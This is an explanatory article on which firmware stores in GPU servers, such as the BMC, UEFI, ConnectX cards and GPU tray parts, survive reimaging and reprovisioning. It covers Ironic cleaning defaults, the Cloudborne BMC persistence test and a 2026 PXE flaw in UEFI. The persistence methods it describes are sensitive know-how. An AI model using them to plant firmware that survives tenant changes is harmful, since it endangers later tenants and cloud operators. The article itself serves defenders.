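# Which firmware in a GPU server survives reimaging and reprovisioning

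## What do reimaging, reprovisioning and "firmware store" mean?

A GPU server is a rack-mounted computer with several graphics processing units (GPUs), often eight, as well as ordinary processors, memory, disks and network cards. Operators rent these servers out whole or pass them from one team to another. Reimaging means erasing the disks and installing a fresh operating system, which operators do between users. Reprovisioning is the whole process of taking the server back, reimaging it, perhaps resetting some settings or updating some components, and preparing it for its next use.

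Reimaging deals with a server's disks, but the server also keeps code, called firmware, in dozens of small memories elsewhere. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and sits in the hardware's own non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. A firmware store is any such memory that belongs to a component and not to the operating system, whether it holds program code or the configuration of a programmable logic chip.

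*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) divides a machine in much the same place. It separates the software, meaning the operating system and its applications, from the platform, meaning the hardware and firmware that bring the machine to the point where it can load an operating system. A platform may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware. A footnote explains that the guidelines leave out the operating system's loader because an owner can replace both the loader and the operating system completely and leave the platform intact. For the same reason, replacing them is not enough to clean a server. The 2017 document was a draft. NIST issued the final version in May 2018, and current specifications such as OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* still build on it.

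### Why a computer keeps code outside its disks

A processor that has just received power cannot read a disk, because its main memory does not work yet and it has no driver for the disk controller. The code that sets up both has to be stored somewhere the processor can read without them. On most motherboards, that is the SPI flash, a small memory chip on a simple serial bus.

*Security Below the OS* (Surve, Brodt and colleagues, 2023) describes the boot sequence for UEFI, the firmware that starts the main processors and hands over to the operating system. The processor fetches its first instructions from the SPI flash and uses its own cache as temporary working memory. It then initialises main memory and loads device drivers. UEFI starts the operating system only after these steps, from the EFI System Partition, a small disk partition for boot loaders.

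Other components need their own firmware for different reasons. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. It works even when the server is shut down, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) points out, so it can hardly depend on the server's operating system for its code. A drive needs firmware to complete its first read. Even some power supplies and fans contain a microcontroller with firmware, according to Regenscheid.

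### The kinds of memory that hold it

Surve and colleagues list what the motherboard's SPI flash holds besides UEFI code: settings such as the boot order; the keys for Secure Boot (the signature check on boot loaders); start-up code for particular hardware (option ROMs); and, on some systems, a recovery copy of the firmware. The contents vary by manufacturer. Since all of this can share one chip, a procedure may rewrite one region and leave another unchanged.

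EEPROM is an older, smaller kind of memory that a device can rewrite one byte at a time. Designers mostly use it for identity and calibration data. The value in use may differ from the value in the chip, because Linux drivers can load substitute values from disk at start-up. The Linux Kernel's *Introduction* to its firmware interface lists these as EEPROM overrides.

Some components run their own full operating system and need far more storage. In a GPU server, the usual example is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. eMMC suits these components because it combines gigabytes of flash and a controller in one part. That controller may have firmware too, as Regenscheid notes, so one firmware store may contain another.

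Many controllers keep their code in flash on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Complex programmable logic devices (CPLDs), the chips that control power sequencing and board signals, typically store their configuration the same way and keep it until somebody reprograms them. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a larger kind of logic chip, usually loads its configuration from a neighbouring flash chip at each power-up. A technician can clip a chip programmer onto the pins of a separate flash chip, but can reach memory inside a controller only through whatever programming port the controller offers.

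Drives keep their firmware in a reserved area, in flash or on the platters, outside the addresses the server uses for data. Software that overwrites every sector it can address therefore doesn't change the firmware.

Finally, some memory cannot be rewritten. The factory sets the contents of a mask ROM when it makes the chip, and a blown fuse cannot be restored. Regenscheid says this protection is strong but prevents the manufacturer from ever patching a bug there. Mask ROM survives every cleaning procedure short of replacing the part, but an intruder cannot write to it either.

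### Code, settings and host-loaded firmware

People say "the firmware" for three different things, and cleaning procedures treat them differently.

Executable firmware is code, and settings are stored data that change how the code behaves, such as the boot order or the Secure Boot policy. Regenscheid counts values fixed inside the firmware image as code, because only a new image can change them. Code updates commonly leave settings unchanged by design. The Linux Kernel's *Devlink Flash*, which documents a common Linux interface for updating device firmware, specifies that unless the administrator asks otherwise, the device should replace only the firmware binaries and preserve both settings and identifiers such as network addresses and serial numbers. A malicious setting can therefore survive an update that replaces all the code. Malicious code can likewise survive a reset of the BIOS to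 factory defaults, because the reset changes only settings.

Host-loaded firmware is device code that the driver sends from the disk to the device at each start. *FIRMLOAD(9F)*, a manual page from the Unix-like operating system Tribblix, explains that this method is mainly for devices without non-volatile memory for firmware. For example, NVIDIA GPUs from Turing onward contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), which takes over initialisation and management tasks. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP's code is stored in ordinary files under /lib/firmware/nvidia/575.64/, where 575.64 is the driver version. Reimaging removes those files along with everything else on the disk, but it doesn't affect the VBIOS, the image that starts the GPU and is stored on the GPU board. The "GSP Firmware Version" shown by NVIDIA's query tool can be confusing because it refers to a file on disk.

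Some devices use firmware from both onboard storage and the disk. The Linux documentation describes hardware that stores a basic image on the board and receives the rest from disk, and hardware that can automatically flash a new image from disk into its own memory. When a device has flashed itself this way, reimaging removes the file along with the old disk image but doesn't erase the copy in the device's memory.

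The EFI System Partition causes similar confusion because it is on a disk, but code there runs before the operating system does, so malware stored there is often called UEFI malware. BlackLotus works by placing an older Windows boot loader on the machine, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Windows boot loaders are stored in that partition, so erasing the whole disk removes the loader. According to *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026), MoonBounce resided in the SPI flash, which erasing the disk does not affect.

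### From a reinstall to a new part

An operator has roughly seven procedures to choose from, in rising order of how far they reach into the hardware.

| Procedure | What it writes | What it typically leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system reinstall | The system partitions of the boot disk | Other disks and all firmware code |
| Disk sanitisation | The data areas of the drives | The drives' own firmware and every store elsewhere |
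| Node cleaning | The disks, plus any settings or firmware steps that the operator has enabled | Every store for which no step runs |
| Ordinary firmware update | The main image of a component at the wrong version | Components already at the right version; settings; often a second copy |
| Forced rewrite | The main image, whatever its version | Settings, and any copy that the update tool does not address |
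| External programming | The whole of one memory chip | Other chips, and memory inside controllers |
| Replacement of the part | Nothing; the store leaves with the part | Every part that stays in the server |

The order is rough because the procedures do not include one another. For instance, reprogramming a motherboard chip does not affect the disks, and replacing a network card does not affect the motherboard.

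*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitisation as making access to the target data on the media infeasible for a given level of effort. The aim of sanitising a disk is to keep the next user from reading the last user's data, and a drive can meet that aim fully with its firmware unchanged. In a hardware-assisted erase, the drive's own controller does the erasing, so its existing firmware has to run.

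Node cleaning is the automated stage of reprovisioning. The term comes from OpenStack, open-source software for running clouds, whose Ironic service manages physical servers. Ironic runs a list of steps in order of priority and skips any step with priority zero. According to OpenStack's *Node cleaning*, the steps that erase disks are on by default, but the steps that update firmware have priority zero, so they run only if an operator turns them on.

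An ordinary update first compares versions. The Linux documentation recommends looking up the wanted version for the device, reading the version stored on it, and writing the new image only if the two differ. The update may not take effect immediately, because many devices keep running the old code until a reset, so Linux lists the stored and running versions separately. A forced rewrite skips the comparison and writes the image even if the versions match.

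Ordinary updates and forced rewrites both normally depend on code already in the component to receive and write the new image. In external programming, a technician instead connects a hardware programmer to the memory chip and writes the image directly to it while the component's own firmware is not running. This is slow and requires opening the server.

### When a store survives

A store survives a procedure if its bits are unchanged once the procedure has finished.

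Suppose an intruder has altered some of the code on a network card with a single flash chip, without changing the version number. A reinstall writes to the boot disk, so the altered code survives. It also survives disk sanitisation and node cleaning with the default steps. An ordinary firmware update leaves it in place too, because the update tool sees that the version numbers match and stops. A forced rewrite skips that comparison and sends the same vendor image to the card, which overwrites the alteration if the card really performs the write.

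A firmware store survives reimaging or reprovisioning if altered bits in it would still be there afterwards. Comparing its contents before and after is not enough, because a forced rewrite of an untampered store may leave exactly the same bits. A store can also survive in part, when an update replaces the code but preserves the settings. Survival is not evidence of tampering, since nearly every firmware store on a healthy server survives a reinstall. Nor does it imply that the code still runs, because a security chip may block a component whose firmware fails a check while leaving the bits in place.

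### Signed updates and rollback protection

Vendors sign firmware so that a component can reject an image from anyone else. In Regenscheid's scheme, the vendor signs the image with a private key. The component keeps the matching public key, or a hash of it, in protected storage and verifies the signature before the update is complete. But Linux's general mechanism for sending an image to a device, described in the Linux Kernel's *Firmware Upload API*, leaves any checking to the driver or the device, so in practice the strength of the check depends on who built them.

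A signature check on an update examines the incoming image, not what is already in the store. Regenscheid treats checking the store as a separate task, detection, with its own requirements. An old image with a known security hole can also pass the signature check, because its signature is still genuine, and an attacker could install it to exploit the hole. Rollback protection prevents this by checking version numbers and blocking unauthorised downgrades. It can also hinder operators, since a device may reject an older image that the operator trusts, or require somebody to be physically present to approve it. Regenscheid does not accept a remote console as physical presence, so this condition takes a lot of work to meet in a large data centre.

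### Who can reach the stores, and when it matters

An administrator can reach a firmware store in-band, through the server's own operating system, or out-of-band, through the BMC and the management network. The in-band route is convenient, but anyone who controls the operating system can use it, including the tenant of a rented physical server.

According to OpenStack's *Security Overview*, Ironic runs the tenant's system directly on the hardware, with no virtual machine in between, so a tenant with administrative rights in the system also has them over the machine. Most servers' default settings do not stop such a tenant from changing device settings and potentially flashing new firmware before returning the server. Ironic ships with no code to check or repair firmware, and OpenStack encourages operators to write their own cleaning steps. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated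 the risk on a rented IBM cloud server and named the problem Cloudborne.

A server that returns to service after an intrusion poses the same problem, made worse because incident responders commonly treat a reinstalled machine as clean. ESET, the security company that discovered LoJax, the first UEFI rootkit found in a real attack, warns that corrupted firmware can survive a reinstall and even a new hard disk. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues make the same point about the SPI flash. Rewriting everything at once may not be the right response either. Regenscheid cautions that overwriting a firmware image may destroy evidence of how the attack worked, and that restoring the version the attacker exploited may let the attack happen again.

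## Which firmware stores does a GPU server contain?

No single document lists every firmware store in a GPU server. For the DGX line, NVIDIA's own GPU servers, the closest is the component table that comes with each firmware release. The table in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, lists 22 kinds of component, counting a part only once if it has alternative suppliers. It rarely shows how many of each component the server contains, and it omits the ConnectX-7 network cards. Most of the counts below therefore come from NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*, which gives an itemized sample inventory of an H100 system. The counts for drives and network cards come from NVIDIA's hardware overview.

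Together these documents account for 76 components with firmware in one DGX H100, or 77 with an optional network card.

### The motherboard tray

A DGX H100 has two main assemblies. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the motherboard tray carries the CPUs, their support chip (the PCH) and the BMC, while the GPU tray carries the GPUs, the NVSwitches that connect them, and its own management controller, the HMC. The release table also lists the power supplies under the motherboard tray, although they slot into the chassis.

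The UEFI and the BMC each have an ERoT, a security chip that checks their firmware before letting it start. The processors and the PCH have no rows of their own because Intel servers normally keep their code in the same flash as the UEFI. There are two CPLDs, one on the motherboard and one on the midplane, the board that joins the trays. Two Broadcom switches and two Astera Labs retimers handle PCIe, the fast bus between the processors and the devices plugged into them.

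Each of the six power supplies has three version numbers, which NVIDIA labels Primary, Secondary and Community. The table gives versions for two makes of power supply, two models of M.2 drive and three of U.2 drive, so two servers sold under the same name may need different firmware images.

Two rows cover an Intel 10-gigabit network port on the motherboard and the Intel E810 network adapter, which matches the optional dual-port card in slot 3. The last two rows cover the TPM, a chip that stores keys and boot measurements, and the FRU data, which are the part and serial numbers that identify a replaceable unit. The FRU row is the only one of the 22 that is purely data.

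### The GPU tray

The release table has seven rows for the GPU tray: VBIOS, NVSwitch, ERoT, HMC, FPGA, PCIe switch and retimer. The single ERoT row covers fifteen chips in the sample inventory. Judging by their names, they protect the eight GPUs, the four NVSwitches, the HMC, the FPGA and the PCIe switch. The inventory lists no ERoT for the tray's eight retimers, or for the CPLDs, power supplies, PCIe switches or retimers on the motherboard side.

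The inventory also lists twelve InfoROMs, one for each GPU and NVSwitch. An InfoROM is a small store of configuration and state, so it counts here as data. The "Up-To-Date" column shows "No" for all twelve because, according to NVIDIA, the GPU and NVSwitch firmware images cannot update these stores out-of-band.

NVIDIA sells much the same GPU assembly to other server makers under the name HGX, so this half of the inventory applies fairly well to other companies' eight-GPU H100 servers. The motherboard half does not, because each maker designs its own motherboard.

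### The network cards

The DGX H100 has ten ConnectX-7 devices. Eight have a single port and connect the server to the cluster's InfiniBand network. NVIDIA groups these eight into modules of four. The other two devices are dual-port Ethernet cards for storage and management.

Linux shows twelve ConnectX ports, mlx5_0 to mlx5_11, but counting ports gives the wrong number of stores. Each card has one 256-megabit SPI flash chip and a 128-kilobit EEPROM for its parameters, according to NVIDIA's manual for the plug-in version of the card. Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*, written for a newer rack system, instructs technicians to update every ConnectX-8 port individually. On the BlueField-3 DPU in the same machine, however, updating one of the two ports updates the whole adapter.

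NVIDIA's *Version 1.0.0*, which describes an early H100 release, has a table row for ConnectX-7 with firmware version 28.36.2024. The July 2026 table has no ConnectX-7 row, and NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* gives a separate procedure for updating the cards. An operator who uses the current table as a checklist will therefore miss ten devices that run their own code and handle nearly all the server's traffic.

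### The inventory of one DGX H100

NVIDIA specifies the type of memory for the ConnectX-7 but not for most other parts. The best substitute is a statement of volatility, in which a server maker lists the parts that keep their contents without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* (2021) covers the XE8545, a four-GPU server, and Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* covers an ordinary server without a GPU tray. The memory column below relies on these two statements for the UEFI, BMC, CPLDs, power supplies, onboard Ethernet and TPM. A DGX may differ in detail from the servers they cover. A dash means none of these documents specifies the type of memory.

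| Component | Job | Memory that holds its code | Number in one H100 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motherboard tray** | | | |
| UEFI | Starts the processors | SPI flash | 1 |
| BMC | Manages the server remotely | SPI flash and eMMC | 1 |
| ERoTs | Check the UEFI and BMC firmware | – | 2 |
| CPLDs | Control power sequencing and board signals | Flash inside the chip | 2 |
| Power supplies | Convert and regulate power | Flash inside microcontrollers | 6 |
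| PCIe switches | Route PCIe traffic | – | 2 |
| Retimers | Restore PCIe signals | – | 2 |
| Onboard Intel Ethernet | Provides a 10-gigabit network port | SPI flash | 1 |
| Intel E810 card | Provides two 100-gigabit ports | – | 0 or 1 |
| M.2 drives | Hold the operating system | Reserved area of the drive | 2 |
| U.2 drives | Cache data | Reserved area of the drive | 8 |
| TPM | Stores keys and boot measurements | EEPROM, listed for keys only | 1 |
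| **Network cards** | | | |
| ConnectX-7 | Connects to the cluster and storage | SPI flash | 10 |
| **GPU tray** | | | |
| VBIOS | Starts a GPU | – | 8 |
| NVSwitches | Carry traffic between GPUs | – | 4 |
| ERoTs | Check the firmware of other chips | – | 15 |
| HMC | Manages the tray | – | 1 |
| FPGA | Provides programmable board logic | Usually a separate flash chip | 1 |
| PCIe switch | Routes PCIe traffic | – | 1 |
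| Retimers | Restore PCIe signals | – | 8 |
| **Total** | | | **76 or 77** |

The sample inventory has 66 entries, of which twelve are InfoROMs and 54 are components with code. It omits the ten drives, the ten ConnectX-7 devices, the onboard Ethernet port and the TPM, which bring the number of components with code to 76.

The DGX probably has more memories than components. Each power supply has three version numbers, which suggests that it contains three controllers. This is plausible because Dell's document lists three microcontrollers in one 2,400-watt supply and two in another. Three controllers in each of the DGX's six supplies would add twelve stores. The BMC on Dell's server also uses two chips, a 4-megabyte SPI flash for the boot loader and an 8-gigabyte eMMC for most of the rest, and Supermicro lists the same pair. If the DGX is built similarly, the total is about 89, not counting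 any second copies.

Counting rows can also give too high a figure. Dell lists the primary and recovery BIOS flash in separate rows, but both rows have the same chip designator, U514, so they may describe two parts of one chip. A reasonable estimate for a DGX H100 is between 75 and 90 code stores, plus any the release table omits.

### What the release tables leave out

Some of the omitted parts hold only data and no program. In the DGX H100, these include 32 small EEPROMs, one on each memory module. Each EEPROM, known as the SPD, stores the module's size and timing for the UEFI to read. Dell lists the contents of a similar EEPROM on its storage adapter as memory configuration data.

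Dell lists eight voltage regulators for the processors and memory, and describes their contents as operational parameters that the factory programs over a simple serial bus. By that description they hold data and no code, but a wrong voltage setting can still do harm, and Dell states that the regulators have no write protection. Supermicro lists its regulators as non-volatile and says the owner need take no action because they hold no user data, but that advice addresses leaked data, not altered settings.

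The evidence is mixed on whether fan control involves a firmware store. NVIDIA's tables don't list fans, although its service manual treats the front fan modules as replaceable parts. Dell's server has a firmware store for fan control, a CPLD on the power distribution board that also controls the power supplies. Supermicro lists an EEPROM on its fan board but does not describe the contents. In a DGX, the BMC or one of the CPLDs already in the table may control the fans.

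Dell's list also includes a class of part for which NVIDIA has no row at all, the small microcontroller that looks after one board or panel:

- The drive backplane has a processor with half a megabyte of flash for its firmware and identity data.
- The status light has a microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of flash.
- The optional LCD bezel has one with 256 kilobytes, including its own boot loader.
- Each riser, the board that holds expansion cards, has one with 8 kilobytes. Dell gives its purpose only as "Riser information", but the BMC updates it automatically, and a microcontroller does nothing without a program, so it presumably holds code.

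A DGX also has drive bays, a front panel and expansion boards, so it probably has microcontrollers of this kind, though it may not use the same parts.

Optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light at each end of a fibre, contain firmware. The manual for NVOS, the operating system of NVIDIA's NVLink switches, has a section on upgrading transceiver firmware. The DGX H100 ships without cables or transceivers, so its release table doesn't cover them, and the operator has to track them separately. Transceivers are also easy to move, so a technician may move one from a suspect server to a clean server without thinking of it as a computer part.

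### How newer systems differ

NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, also from July 2026, lists the same motherboard tray components at the same versions as for the H100, apart from the FRU data, and the package files for that tray have the same names. The GPU tray has different firmware, and its table has no PCIe switch row. Exact counts for the B200 are harder to get because the B200 edition of NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* appears to reuse the H100's sample output, including the version numbers and the PCIe switch.

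The B300 is a bigger change. In NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, the ConnectX-8 network devices are on the GPU tray, BlueField-3 DPUs are added to the motherboard tray, and there are no retimers. The B300 edition of NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has 70 entries, including twelve power supplies. The labels on these entries need checking. Two begin with "CX7NIC", which suggests ConnectX-7 cards, but they are probably the BlueField-3 DPUs, because their version numbers start with 32, as the BlueField-3's does in the release table.

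A server is harder to define in a rack-scale system such as the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs across a whole rack. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Firmware Update Guide* (2025) gives sample inventories with four GPUs in each compute tray, so the rack needs eighteen of these trays. The NVSwitch chips are in nine separate switch trays.

| | DGX H100 | DGX B300 | GB200 compute tray | GB200 switch tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
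| GPUs | 8 | 8 | 4 | None |
| NVSwitch chips | 4 | 2 | None | 2 |
| ERoTs | 17 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| CPLDs | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Retimers | 10 | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Power supplies | 6 | 12 | In power shelves | In power shelves |
| Entries in the sample inventory | 66 | 70 | 33 | 16 |

Much of the drop in ERoTs after the H100 comes from the GPUs, which no longer have separate ERoTs in the inventory. A full rack has 738 entries, some of which are data, based on 33 for each compute tray and 16 for each switch tray. This total excludes the compute trays' drives and the power shelves. The power shelves have firmware both in the power supplies and in a controller that manages them.

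Each switch tray is a separate computer, with its own BMC, BIOS, solid-state drive and operating system. The switch trays carry the traffic between the GPUs of every tenant in the rack, but an operator can reimage all eighteen compute trays without writing to any switch tray's disk or firmware.

Compute trays also need several firmware updates. For the GB300, the GB200's successor, Lenovo gives separate procedures for the BMC, the UEFI, the HMC, the ConnectX-8 boards, the DPU and the two kinds of drive. The HMC package also updates the processor and GPU firmware, but the network boards and drives each need commands run from the tray's own operating system.

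## What does a standard reprovisioning cycle rewrite?

By default, the reprovisioning cycle in Ironic, OpenStack's provisioning tool, rewrites a server's disks and, on some makes of server, a few settings, but no firmware code. Ironic is the easiest provisioning tool to follow because OpenStack publishes each of its cleaning steps. Commercial clouds mostly publish assurances, which are harder to judge.

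### One cycle, stage by stage

The cycle begins when a tenant returns the server. Ironic moves the server from the "active" state to cleaning, and this transition changes only Ironic's own records. According to OpenStack, new servers also go through automated cleaning before their first workload.

Ironic then restarts the server, usually from the network using PXE, which Intel introduced in 1998, according to Quarkslab's *PixieFail*. The UEFI obtains a network address, downloads a small operating system and runs it from main memory. This temporary system contains the ironic-python-agent, a program that carries out the disk steps. The network boot may change a boot setting and add entries to the BMC's log, but it replaces no code. It also depends on the existing firmware, because the UEFI, BMC and network card all run whatever the last tenant left before any cleaning step starts.

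By default, Ironic erases disks in two passes. The first destroys each disk's metadata, such as its partition table, so that the server cannot start the old workload again. This takes seconds to minutes, but a specialist might still recover the data. The second pass erases all the data, preferably with the drive's own secure-erase function. This can take hours or days if some drives lack a fast version of that function. If Ironic cannot erase a drive securely, cleaning fails, unless the operator has allowed it to overwrite the drive from software instead. Operators can also choose a faster step that uses hardware erasure on NVMe drives and destroys only the metadata on the rest. All of these steps write only to the drives' data areas.

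Whether Ironic resets settings depends on who made the server. On HPE servers, whose BMC is called iLO, three resets run by default:

- The iLO password, at priority 30.
- The Secure Boot keys, which return to the factory set, at priority 20.
- The BIOS settings, which return to their defaults, at priority 10.

The last two work only on ProLiant Gen9 servers and later. Ironic has similar key resets for Dell and Fujitsu servers, and for any server that supports Redfish, a standard web interface for server management. By default, these resets have priority zero, so they do not run. A DGX has a Redfish BMC, so the generic Redfish driver is the natural choice for it. With that driver's default settings, the previous tenant's Secure Boot keys would stay in place.

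Finally, Ironic installs the next tenant's image. Normally it boots the temporary system from the network again, and the agent checks the image against a checksum before using it. The checksum covers only the disk image. The new image also includes its own host-loaded firmware, the only device code that the default cycle replaces.

| Stage | Written by default | Written only if the operator arranges it |
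|---|---|---|
| Release | Ironic's own records | – |
| Network boot | Main memory; possibly a boot setting and BMC log entries | – |
| Disk erasure | Disk metadata, then the data areas | – |
| Settings reset | On HPE servers, the iLO password, Secure Boot keys and BIOS settings | Equivalent settings on other makes |
| Firmware update | Nothing | The images that the operator lists |
| Installation | The boot disk, including host-loaded firmware | – |

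### Firmware steps that Ironic has but does not run

Ironic ships with code that modifies firmware and its settings. The resets on HPE servers change settings, and the drivers for HPE, Dell, Fujitsu and generic Redfish servers each include a step that updates firmware. The 2023.1 edition of OpenStack's security guide says Ironic ships with no code to check or modify firmware or its settings, which, taken literally, is wrong about modifying. The claim makes more sense as a description of the temporary system, which has no firmware steps until an operator adds them.

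The claim about checking is better supported. None of the management steps for those four kinds of server compares stored firmware with a known good copy. HPE's update step requires a checksum for every image, but this only shows that the incoming file is intact.

These update steps also cover less of the server than their names suggest. HPE's version can update only the iLO, BIOS, CPLDs, power controller and chassis firmware. That leaves out GPUs, network cards and drives, which make up a large part of a GPU server's inventory. HPE also has a broader step that uses its Smart Update Manager to apply all the firmware components in an HPE service pack, unless the operator names particular ones. However, the service pack contains only the images HPE chose to include.

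Two other step names could mislead somebody choosing steps from a list. Ironic's "known_good_state" step for Dell servers restarts the management controller and clears its job queue, but doesn't replace the controller's code. The "one_button_secure_erase" step for newer HPE servers resets the iLO and the BIOS settings, deletes licences and health logs, and erases the supported storage, but its description doesn't mention rewriting firmware code. Both steps are off by default.

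Before enabling an update step, an operator must prepare a list of images for it. Runbooks, which are stored lists of steps, each with its own arguments, make this easier. Since the 2025.2 release, operators have been able to use a runbook for automated cleaning. Ironic runs the steps in the order given and ignores their usual priorities. An operator can assign different runbooks to different classes of server, so GPU servers could get a firmware step that the others do not. Ironic also matches each runbook to servers by a label, to prevent a step meant for one kind of hardware from running on another.

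A runbook can also make cleaning weaker. OpenStack warns that Ironic does not check whether a runbook erases the disks or performs any other particular step. If an operator lets individual servers have their own runbooks, the owner of a server can substitute one that does nothing. This option is off by default, and OpenStack advises using it only in trusted environments. A customer who wants to know about firmware would therefore need to see the runbook, or the list of steps with their priorities, because it isn't enough to know that a provider uses Ironic with automated cleaning.

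OpenStack also advises operators to work with the hardware vendor beforehand, so that there is less to clean. Its suggestions include using signed firmware for the BIOS and peripheral devices, and blocking access from the server's operating system to the BMC. Blocking access matters because many BMCs still support IPMI, an older management protocol. When IPMI is on, an administrator of the operating system can usually change IPMI settings without credentials, because a related standard requires this.

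MAAS, a provisioning tool from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is if anything less thorough by default. It can erase disks when a user releases a machine, but only if an administrator or user requests it. It can also update firmware on matching hardware during commissioning, when it inspects a machine before use, but someone has to select the updates. In both tools, the process is built around disks, and operators can choose to include firmware.

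### Cloudborne

Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2018), released in February 2019, describes a test of SoftLayer, a hosting business that IBM bought in 2013 and later merged into IBM Cloud. The researchers wanted to rent a physical server, make a harmless change to its BMC firmware, return it, and rent the same server again from a different account.

Eclypsium chose favourable conditions. SoftLayer used some Supermicro servers, which Eclypsium knew from its earlier research were vulnerable. The team also found a data centre that seemed to have only a few servers of one type, which made it more likely that they would get the same server back.

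The first server took about 45 minutes to provision. The researchers recorded its serial numbers and confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware on Supermicro's site, version 3.72. They then replaced the BMC firmware with a copy that differed by one bit, inside a comment in a text file. The change served only as a marker and didn't affect how the BMC worked. They also added a management account with administrator rights, then released the server.

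After several more rental requests they got the same machine, which they recognised by its serial number. The extra account was gone, but the BMC still had the changed bit, its old logs and its root password.

SoftLayer's process changed a setting on the BMC by removing an account, but it left the code unchanged. An ordinary update would probably have skipped the BMC because it was already at the latest version. A new customer could also learn from the logs what the previous one had done, and a former customer who knew the root password could more easily take control of the machine again.

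By Eclypsium's account, IBM was slow to respond. Eclypsium sent its first advisory on 6 September 2018, and IBM acknowledged it four days later. In October, IBM redirected the researchers to two online contact forms. Eclypsium says it got no reply when it announced in November that it planned to publish. IBM's security team posted a public notice on 25 February 2019, one day before the research came out. IBM undertook to reflash every BMC with factory firmware before giving a server to another customer, even if the BMC already reported the current version. It also said it would erase the logs and generate new passwords. If carried out, this forced rewrite and cleanup would deal with everything the test had found left behind.

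IBM rated the flaw as low severity, while Eclypsium gave it 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Eclypsium argued that a BMC has more privilege than the server it manages, because it can reach the server's memory, files and firmware, and can send data out over the network. That seems to describe correctly what an intruder could do. An attacker who plants something in a rented server has little control over who rents it next, which makes a targeted attack harder, but "low" still looks difficult to defend for a flaw that could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

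Eclypsium also says it had seen no sign of IBM's fix as of 16 February, and its paper includes no test from after the notice, so this evidence doesn't confirm that IBM kept its promise. A separate problem is that a BMC may report a successful reflash without having performed one.

The test covered one server at one provider, on hardware that the researchers had picked partly for its known weakness, so it doesn't establish Eclypsium's claim that the problem is common to many cloud providers. Eclypsium also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells firmware security products and recommends that providers check firmware whenever a server comes back. Still, it is hard to see how a provider that had reflashed the BMC could have left that bit in place. The test doesn't show what happened to the other stores in the server, since the researchers altered only the BMC. Nor does a result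 from 2018 establish how IBM or any other provider treats a GPU server now.

### What other large clouds promise

Other providers have described different ways of handling the same risk. Oracle says its cloud uses a dedicated hardware root of trust to wipe and reinstall a server's firmware between tenants. Amazon relies more on prevention. Its servers have a Nitro security chip on the motherboard, which Amazon says stops the tenant's processors from writing to the motherboard's firmware. If this works as described, Amazon should have no tenant changes to undo in that firmware.

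Both designs go well beyond Ironic's defaults, but they are architectural commitments without a list of steps that a customer could check. It is also unclear which components "firmware" covers in them. A tenant of an eight-GPU server would want to know whether it includes the VBIOS on each GPU, the NVSwitches, the network cards and the retimers, or mainly the UEFI and BMC.

### The risk in network booting

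Reprovisioning can also create an opening for an attacker. During a network boot, the server accepts data from the network before an operating system and its usual defences have started. A serious flaw in this stage, CVE-2026-97631, became public in October 2026. It is in the PXE driver of EDK II, the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware.

The mistake dates from April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that the company also found the flaw, in early September, using an internal research model. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. The affected package had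 lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

An attacker needs no password, but must reach the server over the network during the short time it is network-booting. The attack is guaranteed only to cause a crash that stops the boot. Running code also requires knowing the server's exact firmware build. In *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, Harper (2026) finds this somewhat reassuring, because an attack must be tuned to the target hardware and requires some insider knowledge. That reasoning applies better to a mixed collection of office machines than to a GPU cluster, where an operator may run hundreds of identical servers on the same firmware version, and every former tenant has had a chance to see which version that is.

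Servers that boot from a local disk, or that are already running, are not open to attack by this route, according to Red Hat's advice as summarised in ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). A server that changes tenants every week typically boots from the network at least twice a week, once for cleaning and once for installation, while one that stays with a single tenant may go months without a network boot. According to OpenStack's security guide, Ironic by default puts all its servers on one flat network and takes no precautions to keep tenants apart. Another tenant's server could therefore be close enough on the network to attack.

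In a lab test, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was still on. The attack code runs only once and leaves nothing in any firmware store. But according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), it can allow other code to run at every start. If an intruder used the attack to alter a firmware store during cleaning, the disk erasure that followed could finish normally and leave the alteration in place.

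The flaw's discoverers had arranged to disclose it in January 2027, but in September the firmware supplier AMI posted a code change that described it. TianoCore merged the fix on 15 October and published its advisory a week later. Server makers then had to build the fix into their own firmware, model by model.

By early December, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of vendor notices, HPE had released fixed firmware for its ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12 servers and several other lines. Those builds are dated 11 to 13 November. Supermicro was releasing fixes by model, but offered them only on request for many older boards. AMD referred customers to their hardware manufacturers. Some Linux distributions had fixes too, but those packages supply firmware for virtual machines and don't update a physical server's UEFI. The summary has no entry for NVIDIA. The DGX firmware releases from July 2026 came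 out before the fix was public, so a DGX owner should look for a later release.

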